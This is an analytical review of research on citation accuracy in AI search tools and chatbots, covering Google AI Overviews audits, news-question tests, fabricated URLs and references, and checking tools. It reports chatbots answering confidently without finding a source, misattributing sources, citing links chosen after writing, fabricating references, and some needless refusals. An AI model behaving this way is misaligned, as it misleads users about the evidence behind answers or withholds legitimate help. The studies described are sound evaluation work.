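In 2023, 48.5% of sentences lacked full support, and in 2026, 11.0% of claims did. The two audits measured different things, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the problem has shrunk by three quarters.

| | Audit of 2023 | Audit of spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity, YouChat | Google's AI Overviews |
| Questions | Essay topics, Reddit posts, debates, how-to questions, old Google searches | Trending searches in the United States |
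| Unit | Sentence | Single claim |
| Pages that count | Those cited in the sentence | All those cited in the overview |
| Judge | People | A judge model, with a sample checked by people |

The same text can get very different support scores depending on whether sentences, claims or whole overviews are counted. Suppose a sentence says that ABC, NFL Network and ESPN Deportes will broadcast the draft, and the cited pages mention only the first two. Under the 2023 method, the whole sentence fails, for a score of 0 out of 1. Under the 2026 method, the sentence contains three claims, and two of them pass. In Xu and colleagues' data, 11% of claims lacked support, but 58% of overviews contained at least one unsupported claim.

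The two studies also differed in which pages could count as support. In the 2023 study, a sentence with no link failed even if a page cited in the next sentence supported it, which is largely why YouChat did so badly. In the 2026 study, any page the overview cited could count as support for a claim, and the median overview cited eight. Xu and colleagues therefore measured something like citation recall under generous rules. They did not measure precision, so we can't tell from their figure how often a link leads to a page that supports the sentence beside it.

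The 2023 audit's average depended partly on its mix of questions, since recall differed by 19 percentage points between easy factual searches and All Souls essay questions. Google also chooses when to show an Overview, and says it does so when it has high confidence in the response, whereas Bing Chat, Perplexity and YouChat answered almost every question.

Citations may well have improved since 2023, but measuring by how much would mean asking old and new systems the same questions and judging the answers by the same rules. Oumi's test comes closest, because it compared two versions of Google's model on the same number of searches. In that test, the cited pages supported the newer version's answers less often.

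### Links chosen after the answer

All these audits compare an answer with the pages it cites, so they can't show whether the model drew the answer from those pages. Google's own account suggests that it doesn't always do so. Google's *Attribution and Factuality in Search Generative AI Features* is a guide for website owners on how the company selects and checks links. Schwartz (2026) sets out the steps in *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews*. Google gives the model excerpts from the search results, and the model may run related searches. The model writes the response from what it has found "and then cites and links" to supporting pages, a step that Google calls corroboration. Google then decides which of these links to display, weighing their relevance and quality against a clear layout and a diverse set of sources.

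An older Google guide, *AI features and your website*, says that the models identify more supporting pages while generating the response, so that Google can show a wider range of links. A page could therefore appear beside a sentence that the model took from somewhere else. Google could also leave out the link to a page that the model used, and an auditor would then find no support for a claim that did have a source. The guide doesn't say how often either happens, but some of the 7% of claims that no cited page mentioned may have arisen this way.

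In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), Wallat, Heuss and colleagues call a citation correct if the page supports the statement, and faithful if the page also helped cause the model to write it. Suppose a chatbot answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cites a document that says the same. The citation would be correct but unfaithful. If the document said only that Berlin has the best nightlife, the citation would be both incorrect and unfaithful, and would suggest that the model had merely matched the word "Berlin".

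They propose two tests for faithfulness. In the first, someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, and the model should then change its statement or find another basis for it. The ClashEval experiments used a similar method, altering drug doses and dates, but examined answers rather than citations. In the second, someone adds an irrelevant document, and the citations should not change as long as the answer stays the same.

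Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents with citations. The model first answered real Google users' questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it without context to the end of a different document. They asked the question again and checked whether the model now cited the altered document for that phrase.

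The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases (116 of 936) when that document was chosen at random. It did so in 57% of cases when it had rated the document relevant but hadn't cited it, and in 55% when it had cited the document for some other fact. These percentages cover only the cases in which the phrase appeared again in the new answer, which made up 63% to 70% of all cases.

The paper's abstract concludes from this that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which is more than the experiment can show. The 57% is how often one kind of trap worked, and ordinary documents don't have stray phrases pasted onto them. A document about large penguins that ends with the words "Emperor penguin" comes closer to supporting the answer than a random document does, so citing it is less clearly a mistake. The passage that the model had originally cited was also still available. The model could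 have taken the answer from there and added the altered document as a second citation, in which case the answer didn't come from memory.

The experiment shows that this model sometimes chose citations by matching words. Wallat and colleagues tested only one model, in a compressed version, and say that others need testing. They also note that inserting text might change how the model arrives at its answer, a change their method can't detect.

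A correct but unfaithful citation does little harm to someone checking a single sentence, because the page still supports the claim. It matters more when a reader checks a few links and trusts the rest. If the model wrote every sentence from its sources, five good citations are some evidence that the sixth sentence also came from a source. If software or the model found the links after the text was written, the five citations may show only that those statements were easy to find on the web.

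## Questions about the news: wrong sources, outdated facts and failure to decline

News is hard for chatbots with web search because the answer may be newer than the model's training data and may soon change again. The model's memory is then useless or misleading, so the chatbot has to find the right page from the right date. Between early 2025 and late 2026, four groups tested how well chatbots do this.

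In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave eight search tools excerpts from news articles and asked them to identify the articles. Columbia Journalism Review published the results in March as *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. That spring, 22 public broadcasters put news questions to four chatbots and had their own journalists judge the answers. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) ran this study with the BBC and reported it in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025).

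The two later tests used newer models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots with questions about articles the BBC had published the same day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in autumn 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is the first report from a benchmark that puts the same questions to chatbots every day, and it covers ten weeks.

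| Test | Task | Size | Systems | Scoring | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tow Center, February 2025 | Give the headline, publisher, date and web address of the article behind an excerpt | 1,600 queries | ChatGPT, Perplexity, Perplexity Pro, DeepSeek, Copilot, Grok 2, Grok 3, Gemini | Researchers checked the article, publisher and address | More than 60% wrong |
| EBU and BBC, May–June 2025 | Answer questions such as "Who is the Pope?" | 2,709 answers to 30 questions, in 14 languages | Free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity | Journalists rated accuracy, sourcing, context, opinion presented as fact, and added opinion | 45% had a significant problem |
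| Suzgun and colleagues, February 2026 | Choose one of five answers about a same-day BBC article | 2,100 questions in six languages | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Grok 4, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GPT-4o mini | Software compared the choice with an answer key | 88.1% correct on average |
| Full Fact, autumn 2026 | Answer questions on simple facts and on civic topics such as voter ID | 22 questions, asked repeatedly | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok | Fact checkers rated factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility | Many reliable answers, some outdated or too general |

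The list of systems in the last row comes from TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, an October 2026 news story in Turkish that appears to describe the same benchmark.

The percentages measure different things. An answer in the EBU study could have a significant problem without containing a false statement, for example because it left out context. Sourcing was the most common problem (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and context (14%). Gemini also raised the average considerably, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. The other three ranged from 30% to 37% and averaged about 34%.

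We also don't know how a person would have scored. The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study*, which covered an earlier BBC round, suggested that future studies compare how often humans make similar mistakes. None of the four tests makes that comparison. Suzgun and colleagues wanted to, but couldn't organize human readers quickly enough to answer each day's questions. The nearest substitute is a comparison with ordinary search in Huo (2026), *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, which reports that chatbots did better than search engines at not passing on foreign falsehoods, though the AI summaries above search results did worse.

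### Answering without having found the source

The Tow Center's test shows most clearly what chatbots do when a search fails. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers and chose excerpts that, when pasted into Google, returned the original in the first three results. Some publishers had barred the chatbots' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), so the researchers didn't expect every tool to find every article, but they did expect a tool to report when it had found nothing.

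Most tools rarely declined to answer. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 excerpts, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94%. Copilot, however, declined more often than it answered, even though it was the only tool with a publicly known crawler that no publisher in the test had blocked. Its refusals therefore had little to do with access to the articles. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than Perplexity and Grok 2 but also more wrong ones, mainly because they gave definite answers more often.

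Columbia Journalism Review concedes that few people ask a chatbot to trace an excerpt. That objection doesn't apply to the EBU study, whose 30 questions came from ones that audiences had actually asked. Chatbots refused even less often in that study, 17 times out of 3,113 including the broadcasters' additional local questions. Most of the questions had answers that a good search would find, so the low refusal rate isn't a fault in itself. The problem is that chatbots sometimes found nothing and answered anyway.

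Chatbots sometimes find no information about something and conclude that it didn't happen or doesn't exist. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked Perplexity whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on GPB's website, 1tv.ge, and concluded that "according to 1tv.ge, Elon Musk did not use the Nazi salute". Bing made the same mistake in 2023, when it failed to find reviews of a Mexico City bar and said there were none. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked Gemini why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini cited no sources, called this a misconception and suggested that the user might be thinking of science fiction films. Two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days.

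A chatbot should also decline to answer when the question itself is wrong. Suzgun and colleagues tested this by changing one detail in questions about real news. In one case, the BBC had described nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked who the six survivors were. One option repeated the description of the dead word for word. Another, added for the test, was that there wasn't enough information to answer. A chatbot that matched the description without checking who it referred to would choose the wrong option. It would be attaching accurate information to the wrong subject, as Bing did with Gap's gross margin.

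| Model | Noticed the false detail | Chose the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 59% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80% | 55% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-5 | 36% | 19% |

With six options, guessing would give about 17%. On the ordinary questions from the same days, these models scored between 88% and 96%.

Claude's row looks odd because Claude often noticed the error and then chose a wrong answer anyway. In a real conversation this would do less harm than the score suggests, because the user could see the warning. GPT-5 usually gave no warning, and it accepted the false detail 64% of the time. The figures come from 100 English questions per model, all written to mislead, so they don't measure how often an ordinary user's misremembered detail leads to a wrong answer. They do show that a model's high score on well-formed questions is a poor guide to how it handles faulty ones.

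### Copies cited in place of the original

Sometimes a chatbot identified the right article but linked to another site's copy of it. Perplexity Pro did this for three of the ten Texas Tribune excerpts, although Perplexity had a partnership with the newspaper. ChatGPT cited a Yahoo News copy of a USA Today article. USA Today blocks ChatGPT's crawler, but the block doesn't cover other sites that carry the same text, so the copy may be the only version the chatbot can reach.

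Access to a publisher's articles didn't guarantee a correct citation either. The San Francisco Chronicle allowed OpenAI's search crawler, and its owner, Hearst, had a content agreement with OpenAI. ChatGPT still identified only one of the ten excerpts from the newspaper, and gave no link for that one.

A faithful copy supports a claim as well as the original, so someone checking a single fact loses little when a chatbot cites the copy. But the publisher loses credit and visitors, and readers are worse off if they need to know where a report came from or if the copy lacks the publisher's later corrections. The EBU treats wrong attribution of syndicated content as a separate type of error in the toolkit it published with the study.

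In the EBU study, Gemini often named the original source but linked to something else. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how fires in Los Angeles had started, Gemini introduced its explanation with "according to CBC News" and gave five links, none of them to CBC. Gemini made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify in 54% of its answers, and no other chatbot did so in more than 4%.

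The wording of the questions may have caused some of these errors. Each broadcaster began its questions with an instruction to use its own sources where possible, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by adding the broadcaster's name without finding a matching page. People who don't give that instruction might see fewer such errors, so Gemini's 72% rate of significant sourcing problems may not reflect ordinary use.

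The broadcasters also had an interest in the result. Their journalists were judging systems that use their work, and the EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was pressing regulators to enforce existing laws on media and digital services. The test by Suzgun and colleagues is the best answer to this objection because none of them works for the BBC, their software marked answers against a fixed key, and a chatbot got credit for the right fact whichever site it cited.

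Another test from outside publishing is less useful. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), the startup Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions to four chatbots and found that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. That figure combines factual errors with judgments about bias, and News Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the startup graded the answers with its own AI model.

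In the February 2026 test, chatbots often answered correctly without citing the original BBC report. Claude never cited the BBC but answered 90.4% of the questions correctly. GPT-5 cited it in 0.2% of answers and scored 85.0%. Grok cited it in 28.5%. Other sites evidently had the same facts in most cases. The BBC blocks AI crawlers and has threatened legal action against companies that ignore this, so a low citation rate may reflect compliance with the block rather than poor searching.

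### Facts that have changed

Pope Francis died on April 21, 2025, and Leo XIV succeeded him in May. At the end of May, ChatGPT told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was the current pope, and Gemini and Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS the same. Copilot's answer also included the date of Francis's death, with a link to Dutch Wikipedia. The most likely explanation is that Copilot took the date from that page and the claim that Francis was still pope from its training data, and that nothing in the process compared the two statements.

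Old facts can get into an answer in at least two ways. One is that the cited page is out of date. When the BBC asked about bird flu, Copilot said a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The article supports the claim in the sense used here, so a reader who opened the link would have to notice the date to see the problem. The other is that the model uses older information from its training even though the cited page is current. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility while citing a White House page that showed it had already happened.

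Stories that keep changing cause a related problem, because the search returns articles from several stages of the same event. When the broadcasters asked how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, 47% of answers had significant problems, not counting problems with sourcing. The toll was no longer changing much by then, but the early reports were still online. The figure was 9% for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup, which had been settled for years.

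Giving outdated voting rules is a more serious error than naming the wrong pope, which is easy to spot and rarely harms anyone. Before the 2024 European elections, the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, tested three chatbots in four countries. Partly because of outdated data, some answers would have invalidated the vote of anyone who followed them, according to the institute's *How AI chatbots responded to questions about the 2024 UK election*.

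Full Fact built its benchmark around facts of this kind. Its fact checkers compared the chatbots' answers with their own benchmark answers, and one of the five criteria was whether a chatbot recognized that its information might be out of date. The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But they sometimes gave an old policy or figure as the current one.

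Several also gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, patients pay prescription charges in England but not in Wales, so neither "yes" nor "no" is a correct answer for the whole UK. Even if a chatbot uses an accurate, up-to-date page about one nation's rules, its answer can mislead if it doesn't name the nation.

Full Fact found outdated answers more than a year after the EBU's mid-2025 tests, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and the free version of Gemini on 2.5 Flash. The problem had therefore persisted beyond the products the EBU tested. Full Fact's summary doesn't give an overall error rate, so it doesn't show whether the problem had become rarer.

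### Six languages and two answer formats

Four of the six chatbots in the February 2026 test answered more than 90% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Gemini 3 Flash came first with 95.6%, just ahead of Grok 4 with 95.0%, while Gemini 3 Pro got 93.7% right and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90.4%. GPT-5 scored 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. The questions were about details such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and most of the articles were less than a day old.

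The multiple-choice options helped a lot. With web search switched off, the models still chose correctly on 51% to 61% of the questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, when guessing would give 20%. Suzgun and colleagues therefore repeated the test on one day in April with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with them to about 71% without. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell by 11 points and GPT-4o mini's by 22. Three judge models marked the answers written without options and agreed unanimously on 94.7% of them, so marking errors can't explain much of the fall. The lower figure is more realistic, since people don't normally give a chatbot five answers to choose from.

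Scores for English, French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish ranged from 88.9% to 91.3%. Hindi came last for every model and averaged 79.3%. The models could read and write Hindi well, but their searches tended to bring up English pages. For Hindi questions, they cited English Wikipedia more often than any other site, including Hindi news outlets.

One question was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The figure was 7% in the BBC's Hindi article but 10–12% in English maritime sources, which the models used for their answers. The answer key counted this as an error because the question concerned the BBC article. But the two figures may have covered different periods or groups of sailors, and a user with no particular article in mind might have been satisfied with either. In 32.7% of all errors in the test, the model found a page like this, on the right topic but with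 different details. In another 38.8%, it found nothing useful.

Three judge models sorted the errors into these categories, but all three agreed on only 54.5% of them, so the division is rough. Some questions were also faulty. One asked for the length of the border between India and Bangladesh, and the article's rounded figure of 2,500 miles matched a different answer option from the standard figure of 4,096 km.

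The Hindi gap may also be smaller for people in India, because all the queries came from servers in the United States and search engines adjust results to the user's location. The BBC's Hindi service also publishes more local, transport and education stories, and the models did worse on these topics in every language. Comparing stories on the same topics narrowed the gap but did not close it. However, BBC articles are easier to find than most local journalism, so the models would probably do worse on questions about smaller outlets' stories.

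### Different answers on different days

A chatbot can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next. In a trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact put questions to ChatGPT, Grok and several versions of Gemini just before publishing a fact check, and again afterwards. One question was whether the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the country. Grok correctly answered no, but added the false claim that Mamdani had accused Britain of having "lost its moral compass". After the fact check came out, Grok's answer no longer included that claim, but wrongly stated that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York.

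New web pages are one reason for such changes. In the trial, several chatbots corrected themselves by citing Full Fact's own articles. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, says in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that AI companies keep adjusting their models and that the user's location, language, subscription and earlier conversations can all affect an answer. Answers also vary by chance, as they do in Google's AI Overviews.

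This makes complaints about old models hard to settle. Full Fact counted 39 major errors in the first five months of the trial. Google objected that the researchers had reached outdated models through a developer channel, and said that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI made a similar point about the developer channel. The objection has some merit, but Google retested the claims after Full Fact had contacted it about the errors, by which time the chatbot could find published corrections. Gemini 3.1 Pro, from what was then Google's newest generation, also made several of the errors.

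Average scores can stay steady while individual answers change. GPT-5's daily accuracy in the February 2026 test varied with a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points. A system that gets 85% of answers right would vary that much by chance alone if it answered 150 new questions a day, as GPT-5 did, so there is no sign that GPT-5's underlying accuracy changed from day to day. But Suzgun and colleagues asked different questions each day, so their result can't show whether GPT-5 would answer the same question the same way twice.

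The Tow Center ran each excerpt through each tool only once. That is enough to compare the tools across 200 excerpts each, but a smaller result, such as one correct answer out of ten for the San Francisco Chronicle, could easily change on a second attempt. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* describes a better design for measuring this variation, with the same questions asked every day and consistency scored separately. In the first report, Full Fact found a few clear failures of consistency, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

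### What improved between early 2025 and late 2026

The best evidence of improvement comes from the BBC, which took part in the EBU study after running its own smaller study of answers from December 2024. Between the two studies, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% of 362 to 37% of 237, too large a drop to put down to chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31% to 25%, which could be chance. Links improved most clearly. In the first study, 25 answers had no link to a specific page, compared with one in the second.

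The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, and some of the method also changed. The six months between rounds was also a short interval. The EBU said it was looking for ways to repeat the research regularly, but it doesn't appear to have published another round.

No comparison that direct exists for the period since mid-2025. Suzgun and colleagues compare the top scores in their study, about 95%, with those on RealTimeQA, an older quiz on current news, where the best systems reached roughly 60% in 2022 and the low 80s in 2024. They call this comparison imprecise because the older questions came from weekly English-language quizzes. Still, the questions are unlikely to explain the whole difference, and chatbots have almost certainly become better at finding recent facts.

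Chatbots declined to answer less often in later tests. Refusals in the BBC's rounds fell from 13 to one. According to the EBU, NewsGuard, which tests chatbots with false claims in the news, recorded a fall in refusals from 31% in August 2024 to zero a year later, and saw this as a reason why the chatbots repeated more falsehoods. The BBC's figures fit that explanation less well. Gemini gave 12 of the 13 early refusals, and as it stopped refusing, its rate of significant accuracy problems fell from 46% to 25%. Many of those refusals may have been needless, like the ones the Tow Center received when Gemini turned down excerpts merely because they seemed political. Neither count shows whether a chatbot that refuses less now finds the answer, which would be an improvement, or guesses, which would be a step backwards.

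## Fabricated citations: web addresses and references that never existed

Some of the links that chatbots gave in the Tow Center's news test were broken. The reader sees the same error message whether the page has gone offline or the address never existed. The reader may still find an archived copy of a page that has gone offline, but a fabricated address never had a page behind it, so the claim beside it may have come from the model's memory or been made up.

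Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tried to count dead and fabricated web addresses separately in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*.

### Testing whether an address ever existed

The test uses ordinary software and no judge model. For each address, the software does the following:

1. It requests the page the way a browser would. If the page loads, the address is live.
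2. If the site refuses access (error 403), the software doesn't count the address as broken. Academic publishers in particular often turn away automated visitors from pages that people can open.
3. If it gets any other error, or no reply, it looks for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.
4. If the archive has a copy from any date, the address is dead. If it has none, the software labels the address as fabricated.

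Rao and colleagues ran the test on two collections. The first, DRBench, has 100 research tasks in Chinese and English, and its makers had already collected answers from 23 systems. The paper gives a total of 53,090 addresses, but only 23,269 of them came from the ten systems in its results. Rao and colleagues left out the other 13 systems for reasons such as missing text. Three of the 13 had a fabrication rate of 100%, which suggested that they hadn't searched the web.

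For the other ten systems, 5% to 18% of addresses failed to load, and the test labelled 3% to 13% as fabricated. The table shows six of these systems.

| System | Addresses | Fabricated | Dead | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
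| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 18.5% |

Google's deep research system cited an average of 113 addresses per report, of which 13.3%, or about 15, were fabricated. OpenAI's cited an average of 41, of which one or two were fabricated. 65% of OpenAI's broken links had an archived copy, compared with 28% of Google's.

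Rao and colleagues suspect that a system working through many steps may blend parts of addresses it has read into new ones, and that OpenAI's system may cite only pages it has opened. They couldn't check this because neither company publishes how its system works. The explanation would fit the difference between a model that writes out each address and one that writes a short ID, which software then replaces with the address.

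They also conclude that deep research systems fabricate a larger share of their web addresses than ordinary chatbots with search do, at 10.7% against 4.8%. The higher figure mostly reflects Google's system, which supplied nearly three quarters of the deep research addresses. OpenAI's deep research system had a lower fabrication rate than six of the eight ordinary chatbots.

The second collection, ExpertQA, contains 168,021 addresses, gathered by putting questions written by specialists in 32 fields to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. It is larger than the first but of little use for measuring fabrication, because the addresses came from the search tools' own records, not the written answers, and a model has no opportunity to invent an address there. It is more useful for measuring how often search results are out of date. Overall, 8.2% of the addresses failed to load, with rates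 ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. For medical questions put to Claude, the rate was 17.4%.

### Real pages that look fabricated

Rao and colleagues call their fabrication rates lower bounds, but gaps in the Wayback Machine's archive push the rates up. If a real page was never archived and has since gone offline, their test counts its address as fabricated. They acknowledge this in a footnote, yet elsewhere they give the archive's incomplete coverage as a reason to think the true rate is higher.

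The sites that refuse access are a better argument for treating the rates as a lower bound. If a publisher blocks all automated requests, an invented address on its site gets the same refusal as a real one, and the test misses it. Rao and colleagues opened 600 unclear addresses in a full browser and concluded that 89% were live or blocked, but most of these led to a paywall or a blocking page, which shows that the site works, not that the page exists. The rates could therefore be too high or too low, and it would be safer to call them estimates.

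Some pages may also have disappeared between the time the DRBench answers were collected and the time Rao and colleagues tested the links. A system that cites over 100 pages per report probably also reaches more obscure sites, which the archive is less likely to have saved. This could explain part of a rate almost four times OpenAI's on the same tasks, but I doubt it explains all of it.

About 109 of the addresses given by the four ordinary OpenAI models failed, and none of those had an archived copy. Rao and colleagues think these models may write addresses without drawing on their search results. Tracking tags could also explain the result. If a system adds a tag to the end of each address, the archive may have the page only under the untagged address, and every dead page would then look fabricated.

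A newer study, *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), gives a rough idea of how often the label is wrong. Amani, Lee and colleagues analyzed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They used a similar archive test, but looked for an archived copy only when a site reported that the page didn't exist. They separated cited addresses that had appeared in the search results from those that hadn't.

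For ChatGPT, the test labelled 2.0% of the 159,580 cited search results as fabricated, but only 1.0% of the 8,930 addresses that came from outside the search results. The model can't have invented an address that a search engine gave it, so most of the 3,190 search results with this label were presumably real pages that the archive had missed. If Rao and colleagues' test has a similar rate of false alarms, they could account for much of the 3% found for the best systems, but not for most of the 13.3% found for Google's. The comparison is loose, because some of the ChatGPT conversations date from 2023 and their links have had longer to break.

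The systems that Rao and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier. Amani and colleagues also put 1,000 prompts to models from 2026. The test labelled as fabricated one of the 526 search results that GPT-5.3 cited, five of the 4,364 that Grok 4.3 cited and 121 of the 6,790 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cited. Newer models also seem to cite almost nothing but search results. In the donated conversations, search results made up 92.7% of ChatGPT's citations with GPT-4o and 99.9% with GPT-5.2. Fabricated addresses have probably become rare in ordinary chats, but these figures don't separate out deep research systems, which had the highest rate.

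### Letting the model check its own links

Rao and colleagues turned their test into urlhealth, a free tool of just 83 lines of code that a model can call while it answers. The tool classifies each address the model submits as live, dead, probably fabricated or unclear, and the model can then replace it. They gave the tool to three models for 435 of the ExpertQA questions.

| Model | Addresses that failed without the tool | With the tool |
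|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain. The figures without the tool appear to come from the search records, which held 46 addresses per question for GPT-5.1 across the full question set. With the tool, GPT-5.1 proposed 11 per question, so some of the drop may reflect a shorter, more selective list. Another table in the paper gives GPT-5.1 a fabrication rate of 1.8% with the tool, apparently because that rate includes addresses the model proposed and later discarded. The status of between 10% and 20% of addresses also remained unclear, mostly because sites blocked the check.

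Urlhealth works only if the model acts on its results. In an earlier trial, the small model GPT-5-nano called the tool but kept proposing links that it had already flagged. After as many as 14 rounds of correction, the model's answers still contained 48 fabricated addresses, and 7.5% of its links didn't work.

Even a perfect score would show only that the pages load. A model can pass the urlhealth check by replacing a broken link with any working page, whether or not that page supports the claim.

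### References made from real parts

A reference to an academic paper can be wrong in more ways than a web address can, because it combines a title, authors, a journal or conference, a year and often a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). A model can get any of these wrong and still produce a reference that looks right to an expert.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education papers, describes a citation with a real title and the correct conference but entirely wrong authors. The people named were all prominent in the field, but they hadn't written that paper, or any paper together that year. Someone who searched for the title would find it and might not check the names. A real identifier can also make a false reference look genuine. Rao and colleagues describe an early test in which ChatGPT gave five medical references with nonexistent titles and attached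 the database numbers of unrelated papers.

A program that predicts likely text is prone to citing famous researchers by mistake, because their names appear beside so many titles in its training data. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that real researchers named in nonexistent references had published 69% more papers than authors named in comparable genuine references. A chatbot can also replace an unfamiliar name with a more common one. In a test from Szeider's *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026), a model with web search changed the author Ma'mon Abu Hammad to "Manal Abu Hammad".

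Many fabricated references do not correspond to any real paper. Samar Ansari classified 100 fabricated references found in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference. According to Rao and colleagues' summary, 66 were entirely invented, 27 mixed real and false details, and four used an identifier that belonged to another paper.

In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), two of the researchers behind urlhealth, tested how well models with web search handle these details. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and one or two authors of each of 931 real papers, and asked for the reference in BibTeX, a standard format for reference lists. The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct.

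Most of the errors were omissions. The models left out 10.1% of the details, invented 1.8% and took 1.0% from another paper or a different version of the same one. Because the models started from a real title, the test doesn't show how often they would invent a paper when someone asks for literature on a topic. It also required only the first author's surname to match. When Rao and Callison-Burch required all the surnames to match, accuracy on authors fell from 90.7% to 79.6%, although some of the drop came from differences in formatting.

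Accuracy depended heavily on how well known the paper was. The models got 92.7% of details right for highly cited papers from 2010 to 2022, but only 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. They searched the web for nearly all the recent papers, so a failure to search doesn't explain the drop. Accuracy on page numbers fell most, from 93.2% to 41.4%. The models could probably reproduce details of the famous papers from training, but extracted the same details less reliably from search results. Gemini was much more accurate than the others on recent papers, getting 83.4% of details right, against 56.9% for GPT-5 and 54.7% for Claude.

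Knowing which part of a reference is wrong can help a reader judge how serious the error is. When the journal or conference was wrong, the DOI was also wrong 98% of the time, which suggests that the model had described a different paper or version. When the title was wrong, the author was also wrong only 33% of the time, because most title errors were small differences in wording or formatting. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend comparing the author, year and journal with a database. If all three match, the reference is unlikely to describe another paper, though the page numbers may still be wrong.

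### Asking software whether a reference exists

Another chatbot can be asked to do this check. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works with 6,475 genuine references and 2,967 fake ones, counting real papers cited with a wrong author or journal as fake. They made most of the fakes by altering real references, but found 467 in actual manuscripts and other scholarly sources. Those 467 are in a separate part of the set, along with 2,889 genuine references.

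The table gives results for the references from real sources. GPTZero is a commercial detector, and CiteAudit's own system searches the web and then scholarly databases before comparing each detail.

| Checker | Fakes caught | Genuine references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 48% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% |
| CiteAudit's system | 95% | 5% |

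GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 1,379 genuine references, but none in the benchmark's artificial set. Real references are messier, with abbreviations, missing details and several versions of the same paper. Shi and colleagues also found that chatbots didn't reliably search when told to, and that it was hard to tell where the chatbots' evidence came from. They argue that the artificial fakes resemble real ones because GPTZero caught 72% of both. But GPTZero's false-alarm rate on genuine references rose from 17% in the artificial set to 47% in the real one, so the artificial set was much too easy in that respect.

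A false-alarm rate of 5% is still a problem when fakes are rare. If 100 out of 10,000 references were fake, CiteAudit's system would catch 95 of them at the rates in the table, but it would also flag about 510 genuine ones. Around five out of six warnings would be wrong. A person would have to look up each flagged reference before accusing anyone, although checking about 600 references is much less work than checking 10,000.

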